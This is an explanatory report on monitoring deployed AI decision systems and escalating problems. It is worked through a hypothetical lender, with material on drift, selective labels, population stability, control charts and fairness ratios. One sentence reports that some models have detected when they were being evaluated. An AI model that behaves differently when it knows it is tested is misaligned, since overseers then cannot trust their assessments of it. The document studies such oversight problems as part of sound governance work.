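# Monitoring AI decisions after deployment: its role in governance and escalation

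## What monitoring and escalation are, and why governance may need them

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system's inputs, outputs, decisions and effects once it is in use. Escalation means referring a measurement, or a single troubling case, to a person with the authority to review the decision, correct the system or stop it. Both are important where organisations let AI make or influence decisions about people's money. Lenders use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, banks use them to hold suspicious payments, and insurers use them to price policies and sort claims. Testing such systems before release is now common, but serious people disagree about whether an organisation can govern them without also monitoring their decisions afterwards.

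### A definition, six categories and a lender

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give a usable definition of post-deployment monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They take "post-deployment" to begin once a system is at least partly in operation, and "monitoring" to cover any measurement, whether continuous or occasional. They limit the term to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes measures of the wider world such as how fast AI spreads through an economy. They wrote mainly about generative AI, which produces text or images, but they note that the concepts also apply to other machine-learning systems. Credit-scoring models are among these older, simpler systems.

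A hypothetical lender uses a model to score 5,000 loan applications a month and approves 2,000 of them. About 3% of the approved loans default within 12 months. Each default costs the lender 6,000 currency units, and each repaid loan earns it 600. One month's loans therefore include 60 defaults, which cost 360,000, and 1,940 repaid loans, which earn 1,164,000, for a net gain of 804,000. Because one default wipes out the earnings from ten repaid loans, even a small rise in the default rate is expensive. At 4%, the net gain would fall by 132,000 to 672,000. These figures do not cover the 3,000 applicants the lender turned down.

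Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The lending examples are illustrations.

| Category | NIST's question | What the lender might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether loans that the model rated as 3% risks default at about 3% |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often the credit-bureau feed fails, so that the model scores applications with blank fields |
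| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often loan officers replace the model's answer with their own, and whether declined applicants understand the reason they receive |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether one broker's clients all start to report an income just above a cut-off |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the reasons in decline letters match the factors that drove the score |
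| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether declined applicants end up with costlier lenders, and whether they cluster in certain districts |

The categories came from three workshops and 87 papers, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they overlap. For example, a blank bureau field starts as an operational fault, but within a week it becomes a functionality problem, because the scores are wrong, and perhaps a compliance problem too, because the letters give wrong reasons. The last category also fits poorly with their own definition, because a lender cannot find out what happened to a declined applicant by looking only at its system and the parts around it.

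### Watching the model and watching its decisions

A lender can know how accurate its model is but still know little about the effects of its decisions. Monitoring those decisions means checking whom the lender declined and what happened afterwards. Suppose the default rate on approved loans stays at 3% every month. The model would seem to be working well, but the lender could still be turning away several hundred people a month who would have repaid. The lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. Credit scorers have long known about this problem. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, David Hand (2006) wrote that it was so common in personal finance that it had its own name there, "reject inference", which means trying to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved.

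Organisations tend to measure what is closest to their own work. In medicine, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track the stability of the algorithm, the hospitals and firms that adopt it track safety in daily work, and tracking actual health outcomes remains a long-term ideal. Lending has the same split between a provider, which supplies the model, and a deployer, which uses it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that deployer metrics such as retention and task completion show whether a system serves the deployer's goals, but not whether it serves the person affected by it. Our lender's approval volumes, processing times and default rates are metrics of this kind.

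Upstart, an American lending marketplace that relies on AI models, provided a small public example in November 2025. Its third-quarter results quoted its chief executive, Dave Girouard, as saying the platform was "performing exactly as designed" (Upstart, 2025). On the earnings call that day, Girouard said the model had been "overreacting", as American Banker reported in *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). The model had tightened lending over the summer in response to signs of economic stress that later faded. The company's conversion rate, which tracks how many loans it approves, fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter, while applications reached their highest level in over three years. Both statements can be true, because the model did what its designers built it to do and the company then judged the resulting decisions too cautious. Girouard took some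 comfort from the model's return to normal, but this helped only later applicants, not those it had already declined. A lender's own repayment records cannot show which of the declined applicants would have repaid.

### Two kinds of escalation

Escalation also covers two activities that are easy to confuse. Case escalation sends one decision to a person, before or after it takes effect. For example, an underwriter reads an applicant's file because the payslips contradict the income on the form. System escalation raises a problem with the whole system to someone who can change, restrict or stop it. For example, if declines among self-employed applicants double in a fortnight, the head of credit risk hears about it and suspends the model for that group.

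A firm can be good at case escalation and have no system escalation. Suppose the bureau feed fails and the model reads missing credit histories as bad ones. Forty declined applicants call, and each time a loan officer checks the file, sees the mistake and approves the loan by override, replacing the model's decision with the officer's own. A count of these overrides would have alerted the firm to a wider problem, but nobody keeps one. The feed stays broken, and the applicants who did not call stay declined.

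System escalation also has degrees. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes five increasingly serious states for a deployed system: monitored, flagged, restricted, escalated and critical. Minor instability in the results for one subgroup belongs in the first state, which requires only continued monitoring. These states support human judgement rather than replace it. The middle states are mostly what make the proposal useful to a lender, because without them an organisation can only leave the system running or switch it off, and it will usually leave it running.

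### The argument for monitoring

The argument that governance needs monitoring rests on four premises, which are not equally strong.

The case for monitoring begins with the claim that tests before release cannot reproduce real use. Rao and colleagues note that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that generative systems can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by over 100 experts, says that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and calls this problem the "evaluation gap". A credit-scoring model avoids some of these problems because it gives the same application the same score every time and cannot detect when it is being tested.

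A lender cannot test in advance how people will behave once a model is in use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, divide the assumptions behind a medical benchmark into those that researchers can check from records of conversations and those that need outcome data and studies of behaviour. Assumptions about outcomes depend on what users do, which even a well-designed benchmark does not measure. In lending, the users are officers who come to trust the score or ignore it, and brokers who learn which answers help. The test data are also flawed because, as Hand describes, they come from people whom some earlier rule approved, whereas the live model must score everyone who applies. For credit, this older statistical point supports the premise better than the recent findings about generative AI do.

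Conditions also change. Hand studied 92,258 unsecured personal loans that a major UK bank made between 1993 and 1997, each with a 24-month term. He built a classification rule on data from just before that period and did not update it. Its error rate rose, so the borrowers must have changed. This is called drift, which is a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, after a system is built. One bank in the 1990s is limited evidence, but the causes of drift still occur. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) lists economic cycles, new regulation, demographic change and feedback from a model's own decisions.

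Drift is not inevitable, though. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) reports an experiment with inspection data in which a model trained once, on 10,000 cases, classified five later blocks of 2,500. Its average F1 score, a measure that rewards both finding the true cases and avoiding false alarms, was 0.87. Training a new model before every block gave the same average. Only the last two blocks showed a slight decay. The argument for monitoring should therefore assume only that conditions may change and that nobody knows beforehand how fast. This assumption is enough, because the researchers had to measure the model on later data to learn that it had held up.

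The third premise concerns compliance with rules. Suppose the lender's board decides that the lender must not reject creditworthy applicants from one district more often than those from another. No one can tell whether the lender complies without a record of who applied, how the model scored them and what happened next. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) faced the same problem as outsiders in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They searched published reports of 480 AI failures from 2020 to 2026 for keywords suggesting that the firms had met nine requirements in European law and in NIST's voluntary framework. The European Union's data-protection law applied to 219 of the failures, and in 92.2% of those, the public record held too little information to tell whether the firm had complied. This figure measures only what outsiders can see, since a firm may keep good records that it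 never publishes.

This premise also applies only to rules about outcomes, a limit its supporters tend to overlook. An inspector can check a rule about process, such as who approved the model or whether the documentation exists, without live monitoring. Someone who thinks governance should consist of process rules can therefore accept the premise and still see no need for live monitoring.

Finally, escalation needs a trigger and a record. A trigger is a measured condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to act. Participants in NIST's workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" of this sort, and one found it unclear what plan anyone had for the moment an anomaly appears. Rahman and Tabassum give a worked version for credit. Each year their rule measures how far the new applicants differ from a reference group, and its response depends on the size of the difference:

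- If the difference is small, the rule leaves the model alone.
- If it is moderate, the rule corrects the model's probabilities, but only where predicted and actual defaults have come apart.
- If it is severe, the rule retrains the model, and corrects the probabilities as well where performance has already slipped.

On 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, this selective approach cut retraining costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers. The saving depends on assumed costs, with retraining set at five times the cost of a correction. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the drift thresholds by trying many on the same years they used to judge the result. A lender that has to set its thresholds beforehand would probably do worse.

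As for the record, *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes a practice borrowed from software engineering. A detected fault activates a runbook, a written guide that names an owner, the steps for assessing the problem and the fallback, and the team logs each response against the signal that set it off. Agreement on the principle is wider than agreement on who does the work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection, and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users, as matters for future work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", has been the US government's official name for AI since autumn 2026.)

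If the four premises hold, a lender that does not monitor cannot know whether it keeps its own rules about outcomes, and it has no reliable trigger for escalation. Monitoring is then necessary for this kind of governance, but it may not be effective, since a firm can collect every signal and act on none of them. Evidence of effectiveness would be cases in which firms found faults through their own measurements before customers complained, and changed their systems as a result at a cost they could bear.

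### Governments as monitors

Everything described so far could stay inside one firm, but Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments need to take an active part, both by requiring more monitoring and by connecting what different parties already know. They distinguish three types of information. Integration information shows which models sit inside which products and industries. Usage information shows what people do with those products. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider social effects. Model developers, hosts and application companies each hold some of this information, and the public holds hardly any.

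They use "interconnected" to mean both that these types of information are linked to each other, so that someone can trace a harm back to a use and a use back to a model, and that they are linked to specific remedies. In one of their examples, monitoring might show that many companies screen job applicants with the same few AI systems, in which case any bias in those systems would disadvantage the same people at all of those companies. The same applies to credit. If six lenders buy one scoring model, an applicant whom it misjudges will fail with all six, and no lender will see anything odd in its own monitoring.

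Stein and colleagues recommend that governments prioritise incident reporting that connects incidents to the use of particular systems, set up voluntary and compulsory channels for gathering information, start requesting specific data points while building up the staff to analyse them, and support technical aids to visibility such as watermarks and activity logs for AI agents. They prefer that governments start with low-cost measures, such as having officials watch public channels for evidence of harm, and add more demanding schemes as they learn. *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University presentation to a NIST workshop, extends a similar idea by proposing to link government registries of AI systems to incident reports.

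Stein and colleagues argue mostly by analogy. The US Food and Drug Administration watches the effects of medicines across the population and can add a warning or withdraw a product. Accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in hospitals works best where a standard corrective action follows the report. These are respectable precedents, and in each the benefit seems to depend on what happens after the measurement. Stein and colleagues also concede several drawbacks. Monitoring use can expose private data, industry-funded monitoring can be poor, details of misuse can teach criminals, and adoption figures can reveal commercial secrets. They leave open which monitoring approaches work best. They focus mainly on AI that works with language, although they think most of their recommendations apply more widely.

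### Rival views

A lender might prefer to test thoroughly before use, choose a simple model and then largely leave it alone. Hand's work is the best support for this approach. On ten randomly selected data sets, he compared the best result he could find in the literature with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the early twentieth century that separates two groups with a straight boundary. The old method achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the larger class, and in most cases over 90%. Hand argues that sophisticated models add fine detail, which is the first thing to go out of date.

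Hand then showed this happening on the bank's loans. He fitted a linear rule and a more complicated decision tree to a sample of the first 5,000 customers and followed both through to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for 24 months, the bank could not have known the full outcomes of its first 5,000 customers, and so could not have built either model, until about the time the 40,000th arrived. The tree would therefore have come into use just as its advantage ran out. *Comment* (2006), a reply to Hand focused on credit scoring, adds that practitioners are drawn to simple techniques anyway because of the nature of the task. A lender persuaded by this would use a short scorecard with no dominant variable and spend the monitoring budget on something else.

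Simple rules drift as well. By Hand's own account, lenders update their rules every few months because performance degrades, and they could hardly notice that without measuring it. Simple rules may still drift little enough that an annual check is sufficient. Evidence for this would be simple credit models that stayed accurate on later borrowers without being updated, ideally through a recession. The inspection experiment is encouraging, but it comes from another field.

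Others would have a person review every important decision before it takes effect, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. They argue that a bad output then does no harm, and nobody has to wait a year for statistics to reveal it. A reviewer can notice that an applicant's income dipped because of a new baby, which no field on the form records. The applicant also gets a named person who is answerable for the decision. This is feasible for a lender of moderate size. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 5,000 applications a month takes about 833 hours, the work of five or six officers, against a margin of 804,000.

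The view depends on whether reviewers catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and an officer who has agreed with the score four hundred times this month is clearly at risk of it. Reviewers also see one file at a time, so a fault that slightly affects every file may look normal to all of them. Experiments could settle much of this. The results would support the view if reviewers corrected more of the model's mistakes than they added of their own, and kept doing so at working speed on files where mistakes are rare.

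The last alternative is to wait for complaints and make firms pay for the harm they cause. People harmed by a bad decision often know about it first. A lender that must compensate them has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing the next case, and it knows its own business better than a regulator who prescribes metrics. This approach also avoids collecting data on thousands of customers to protect a few. The incident data of Mumtaz and colleagues lend it some support. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought 456 of the 480 failures (95%) to light, while firms' internal monitoring found only 24. In 57.5% of the cases the firm recalled, suspended or removed a system, so outside pressure can apparently be effective.

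But it usually did so after the harm, and the 95% is less impressive than it looks because a database of public failures will miss most of the faults that firms find and fix in private, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Among failures that firms detected internally, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the EU's duty to monitor, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This comparison, which favors internal detection, also needs caution because the coding for that duty took the method of detection into account, which explains part of the gap.

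Relying on complaints has a deeper problem in lending, because a declined applicant rarely knows whether the decision was wrong. Rao and colleagues cite research in which people fail to report harm because reporting is a burden or because they do not know they can. The case for relying on complaints would be stronger with evidence that they arrive early, that they come from the people with the most to lose as well as the most confident, and that firms facing liability repair the system rather than just settling the case.

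## Statistical theory: what monitoring can detect, and how late

A lender can check its model in two ways without waiting for complaints. It can study applications as they arrive, which gives quick but indirect evidence. It can also track who repays, which gives direct evidence but takes a year and covers only the people it lent to. Both kinds of evidence vary by chance, so even a model that is working properly will sometimes set off an alarm.

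### Different applicants or different risks

In lending, x is what the lender knows about an applicant and y is whether that person defaults. Drift can change the mix of applicants, P(x), or the chance that a given type of applicant defaults, P(y|x). The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives the usual names, which are "virtual drift" for a change in P(x) and "real drift" for a change in P(y|x). These names are slightly misleading, because a change in the mix can also do real damage. "Input drift" and "a changed relationship" are plainer terms.

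Suppose an advertising campaign brings the lender more applicants on temporary contracts. This is input drift, and the model may still rate each applicant correctly. Now suppose the applications look the same as last year's, but a large local employer has cut overtime, so borrowers have less to spare than the income on their forms suggests. The relationship between stated income and risk has changed, so the model now underestimates their risk even though its scores look the same as before.

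No analysis of the applications alone can expose this second problem. Average income, the spread of scores and the model's confidence are all calculated from x, so if P(x) stays the same, their distributions do too. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, sets out this argument and checks it on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender whose records are public. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans, then falsified the repayment records of later years by swapping "repaid" and "defaulted" for up to 25% of loans. Four monitors of inputs and scores gave exactly the same readings as before, which was inevitable because none of them used the repayment records. The test still illustrates how a model can be badly wrong while every chart of its inputs looks normal.

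The two changes often occur together. A recession alters both who applies for loans and how well they repay, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that such mixed drift is detectable without outcomes. But input drift is only indirect evidence that a model is wrong. It can show a lender where to look, but the lender needs outcomes to confirm the error. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new credit provider that looks up everyone's credit file for marketing. Every potential customer gains an extra credit enquiry, and a scorecard that counts enquiries as a sign of risk now rates the whole population as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

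### The population stability index

The usual measure of input drift in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. It compares the share of applicants now in each score band, a, with the share expected from the time when the lender built its model, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

The sum runs over all the bands. No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so a gain in one band cannot cancel a loss in another.

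Suppose the lender sorts applicants into five risk bands, each of which held 20% of applicants when it built the model. It approves applicants in the two safest bands, which gives 2,000 loans from 5,000 applications and an average default rate of 3%. This month, the distribution of applicants across the bands has changed.

| Band | Predicted default rate | Expected share | Observed share | Contribution to PSI |
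|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 2% | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 16% | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 28% | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Total | | | | 0.030 |

The usual thresholds come from a 1994 textbook by Edward Lewis. According to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Lewis advised taking no action below 0.10, investigating further between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly rebuilding the model above 0.25. By this rule, the lender's applicant population is stable.

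However, the rule ignores sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the number of applications (n) multiplied by the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose average is the number of bands minus one. Chance alone therefore gives an average PSI of about (bands − 1)/n. For 5,000 applications, that is 4/5,000, or 0.0008. The observed PSI of 0.030 is about 37 times larger, so the shift is real. A single branch that found the same PSI in 100 applications would learn almost nothing, because chance alone gives about 0.04 in a sample of that size.

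This shift is probably large enough to matter, though not every real shift is. The two safest bands now hold 33% of applicants instead of 40%, so approvals fall from 2,000 to 1,650 a month. If the shares had moved in the opposite direction, with 25% in the safest band and 15% in the riskiest, approvals would have risen to 2,350 and the PSI would have been the same. The index measures the size of a change but not its direction, so the lender should look at the bands as well as the total. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap between the two distributions as a measure that is easier to explain to a board. Here the overlap is 93%, so about seven in every hundred applicants would have to change bands for the distributions to match.

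Fixed thresholds work worst in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million data sets for each of several cases. With ten bands, 50 observations and no change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the data sets. With 500 observations and a true shift of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. They count the second result as a failure to detect the shift, which seems a little harsh, since a shift of 0.1 should stay below a threshold of 0.25. Their broader complaint, that nobody has tied 0.25 to any amount of harm, is fair.

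Conventional significance tests have the opposite fault, because in large samples they flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a customer base of 100,000 in which the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of stability (p = 0.15%), although hardly any practitioner would care about the change. Potgieter and colleagues therefore ask the lender to decide beforehand how far the share in any band may move, say five percentage points, and then test whether the shift exceeds that tolerance. The lender still has to choose the tolerance, but can at least base it on what matters to the business.

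A stable average can also hide drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the average predicted risk may hardly change if a shift in one characteristic lowers applicants' scores while a shift in another raises them. A lender should therefore check each input as well as the final score.

### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes are better evidence than inputs, but they arrive late. Suppose the lender's true default rate rises from 3% to 4% in January. Of the 2,000 loans it makes that month, about 80 instead of 60 will default within a year. The standard error of a 3% rate in 2,000 loans is the square root of 0.03 × 0.97/2,000, or 0.38 percentage points. A rise of one percentage point is therefore 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

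The lender can complete this calculation only in the following January. By then it has made another 24,000 loans at the higher default rate, which will lead to about 240 extra defaults and cost 1.44 million. Including the 600 that each of those 240 loans would otherwise have earned, the loss is about 1.58 million, or almost two months of the lender's normal net gain. Better analysis of the January loans would not shorten the delay, because the lender has to wait to see which loans default.

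The lender can, however, look at a cohort before it matures. Banks usually define default as three missed payments within 12 months, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, so a borrower who never pays defaults after three months. If half of a cohort's defaults normally occur by the sixth month, the lender would expect 30 by then and see about 40, a difference of 1.8 standard errors. This evidence is weaker than at 12 months, but it is available six months earlier.

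Lenders can detect a problem even sooner by tracking missed first payments. Suppose 20 borrowers in each cohort normally miss their first payment, and this month 30 do. The increase is 2.2 standard errors, and the lender can see it within about two months. If the lender corrects the problem then, it avoids ten months of lending at the higher default rate, or about 200 extra defaults costing 1.2 million.

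These savings depend on a stable link between early misses and later defaults. Some people miss a first payment because their bank set up the direct debit wrongly, and others because they never intended to pay. A borrower who loses a job in the eighth month may default after paying the first seven instalments on time. The lender needs its own records of how many early misses became defaults, and must keep checking them because this relationship can drift too. Even so, early misses show how borrowers are repaying, which no measure of the applications can show.

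### The people the lender declined

Waiting does not fix selective labels, because declined applicants have no loan to repay. Our lender never sees outcomes for 60% of its applications, and the share can be higher. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans that Lending Club issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications it rejected, so repayment is unknown for 86% of the total. The records of the two groups are also not fully comparable, because the file gives the requested amount for a rejected application but can give a smaller amount, set by the credit department, for an issued loan.

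Selective labels can make a model appear to improve when it has only become stricter. If a lender raises its cut-off, the default rate among approved borrowers falls, even though the model ranks applicants no better than before.

The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would decline. Suppose the lender approves 50 randomly chosen applicants a month from band 3, just below its cut-off, where the model predicts that 10% would default. The lender loses 6,000 on each default and earns 600 on each repaid loan, so it breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%. If the model is right, the lender loses an average of 60 on each of these loans, or 3,000 a month.

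After a year of lending, and another year for the last loans to mature, the lender has 600 outcomes. If the true default rate is 10%, its estimate will have a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.4 points, which is too wide to show whether the band is just above or just below break-even. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate would be well below the break-even rate of 9.1%, and the lender would discover that it had been turning away 1,000 profitable applicants a month, together worth 270,000. The 3,000 a month spent to learn this is small by comparison.

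The sample has to be random. If loan officers pick the declined applicants who look most promising, the results apply only to applicants whom officers find promising. A sample from just below the cut-off also provides little information about the riskiest applicants. Drawing 50 people from all three declined bands would include them, but at an average predicted default rate of 18% it would cost about 29,000 a month. Some of those borrowers would also end up with a debt they could not repay and a damaged credit record, which is an ethical problem as well as a financial one.

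Lenders often prefer reject inference, which requires no extra loans. A typical method, described in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), uses a model trained on approved borrowers to guess how selected declined applicants would have behaved, then adds those guesses to the training data. The added guesses include more defaults than repayments, because any scorecard better than random should have declined the worse risks. This reasoning is plausible, but the added outcomes still depend on the lender's assumptions. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind such corrections in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. The 2026 paper is about automated cryptocurrency trading, where a trader can keep tracking a token's price after deciding not to buy it, whereas a lender has no similar way to observe how a declined loan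 would have turned out.

More sophisticated corrections rely on a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but does not affect approval once repayment and the other recorded characteristics are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in data from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-authored had used months at the current address, which hardly affected approval but also hardly predicted repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test where a useful variable should score at least 10. Of the bank's 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that test, but it was also among those that most influenced approval. The same search also failed in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014, where the credit score affected approval about five times as strongly as it predicted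 repayment.

The failure is hard to avoid because a lender that wants to predict repayment will use every characteristic that predicts it, and using a characteristic disqualifies it as a shadow variable. A usable shadow variable would have to predict repayment but be unknown to the lender, or off limits to it, at the time of the decision. Without one, a random sample of approvals is much stronger evidence than any inference from the applicants who passed.

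### Fairness ratios in small groups

A lender can compare approval rates between groups without waiting for outcomes. Suppose it approves 34% of 200 applicants from one district and 40% of a much larger group from elsewhere. The ratio of the two rates is 0.85, which looks like a clear disadvantage for the district's applicants.

The 34% is an estimate from only 200 people, though. Its standard error is the square root of 0.34 × 0.66/200, or 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the estimate. This makes the ratio uncertain too, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.69 to 1.01. If the lender has set a limit of 0.80, this result is compatible with both a serious breach and equal treatment. To narrow the interval to 0.05 either side of 0.85, the lender would need about 2,150 applicants from the district, or eleven months of applications at the present rate.

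Reacting to every low ratio would not work, because even if the lender treats the district equally, with a true approval rate of 40%, chance will push the ratio below 0.85 in about one month in 25. Across ten such districts, that means about five false alarms a year. In a district with a true ratio of 0.80, the measured ratio will be above the limit in about half of all months. Pooling several months of data delays the answer but is usually better than tightening or loosening the limit.

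Approval rates also don't show whether a difference is justified. To compare how often it rejects creditworthy people in each district, the lender needs to know which of the people it declined were creditworthy, and it can't observe this because of selective labels. Comparing default rates among approved borrowers is little use in a group this small. An approval rate of 34% gives 68 loans, and at a 3% default rate the lender would expect about two defaults, so one more or one fewer would change the rate by half.

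### Control charts and CUSUM

Once outcomes do arrive, the lender has to decide how many defaults should count as a warning. A control chart is the simplest method:

1. Establish the normal level. The lender expects 60 defaults per cohort.
2. Calculate the usual variation. For 2,000 loans at 3%, the standard deviation is 7.6 defaults.
3. Set a limit, commonly three standard deviations above normal, which here is 83 defaults.
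4. Plot each cohort as it matures, and investigate any that reaches the limit.

This chart gives a false alarm only about once in several decades. But if the default rate rises to 4%, a cohort averages 80 defaults, and only about 38% of cohorts reach the limit of 83. After the year it takes the first affected cohort to mature, the lender would wait another two to three months on average for an alarm. If the rate rose only to 3.5%, that additional wait would be about 15 months, because almost every cohort would fall short of the limit.

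The chart is slow because it treats each month separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines evidence across months. The lender first picks a reference value between the normal level and the level it considers worrying, say 65 defaults. Each month it subtracts 65 from the number of defaults and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the lender sets it to zero, so that a good year cannot offset a later bad one. It investigates when the total reaches a limit, here 30.

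| Cohort | Defaults | Difference from 65 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | +6 | 6 |
| 3 | 58 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 76 | +11 | 11 |
| 5 | 72 | +7 | 18 |
| 6 | 79 | +14 | 32: investigate |

None of these cohorts reached 83, so the control chart would never have raised an alarm. The CUSUM gives false alarms about as rarely as the chart does, and it detects a rise to 3.5% in around seven months instead of 15. The two detect a jump to 4% at nearly the same speed. The case for CUSUM is therefore strongest for a lender that fears slow deterioration more than sudden failure.

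### Looking often and finding nothing

A lender that checks 20 measures every month performs 240 tests a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the lender can expect 12 false alarms a year even when the model is working perfectly. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms will be slower to investigate the next alarm.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%, it limits each test's error rate to about 0.02%. A cohort's rate would then have to be about 3.5 standard errors above normal before anyone acted, and a true rise to 4% would be missed in about four out of five cohorts. Tracking fewer measures is often better.

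Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by running several detectors on data that had not drifted. Singh drew a batch at random from a standard data set on adults' incomes for each of 30 simulated days. With ten bands and a PSI threshold of 0.2, batches of 50 records set off an alarm on all 30 days, batches of 100 on 29, batches of 150 on 12, and batches of 200 on fewer than two. Our lender receives about 170 applications a day, so by this evidence it should not calculate PSI daily, and a monthly figure would be far steadier.

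The exact rates should be treated with caution because they are much higher than in the simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, where, with ten bands and 100 observations, a threshold of 0.25 was crossed less than 1% of the time. Singh's detectors used a slightly lower threshold, which explains part of the gap, and watched 14 characteristics, which may explain more, but these differences probably don't explain all of it. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of small batches than about the value of the correction.

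Another way to check often without accumulating false alarms is "testing by betting", which *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies to deployed models. A hypothetical sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets, loan by loan, that the default rate has risen from 3% to 4%. Each default multiplies the stake by 4/3, and each repaid loan multiplies it by 96/97. If every loan's true chance of default is 3% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable to the sceptic, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the lender checks. A cohort with 80 defaults would raise the stake to about 23 and justify an alarm, while one with 70 would leave it close to 1.

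The guarantee makes detection slower when defaults rise after a run of ordinary cohorts. An ordinary cohort with 60 defaults shrinks the stake to about 0.06. After a year of such cohorts almost nothing remains, and the sceptic would need about another year of bad cohorts to recover. A lender could restart the bet regularly, much as a CUSUM restarts from zero, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

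### Monitoring with few outcomes or none

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a monitoring method that needs no outcomes after release, so it avoids the wait for them. D3M learns a range of models that fit the training data reasonably well. It measures how much these models disagree with the main model on familiar cases, and raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often on new ones. The idea is that they will tend to disagree more on cases unlike those in the training data, where the main model is also more likely to be wrong.

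On images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, D3M detected harmful changes in 89% of runs with ten cases and 99% with 50. On a table of heart-disease patients, it detected them in 69% of runs with 50 cases, though the rate varied widely between runs. A simpler method, which trains a classifier to tell old cases from new, reached 98% on the same table. Loan applications look more like the heart-disease table than like tissue images, so the heart-disease results are more relevant to a lender. Nguyen and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10% in these tests, which would mean about one false alarm a year for a monthly check.

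D3M did well at ignoring harmless change. It raised few alarms on hospital records from after 2018, where a model's accuracy had hardly slipped. This is an advantage over the PSI, which responds to any change in the mix of cases. However, D3M's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about what kind of change has occurred. If the relationship between applicants' characteristics and their outcomes changed while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the models would disagree as much as before.

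Solozobov combined four simple monitors into a single severity score, with weights and thresholds partly taken from industry habit. Applied to the Lending Club data with a model that nobody updated after 2008, the score reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until the data ended in 2018. The default rate ranged from 15% to 27% over those years, but the score could not be used to tell the better years from the worse ones. Solozobov describes this as a stress test, and a lender that updated its model would see less drift. Still, a score that is always critical gives nobody a reason to act on one day rather than another. Solozobov concludes that organisations also need periodic checks against real outcomes.

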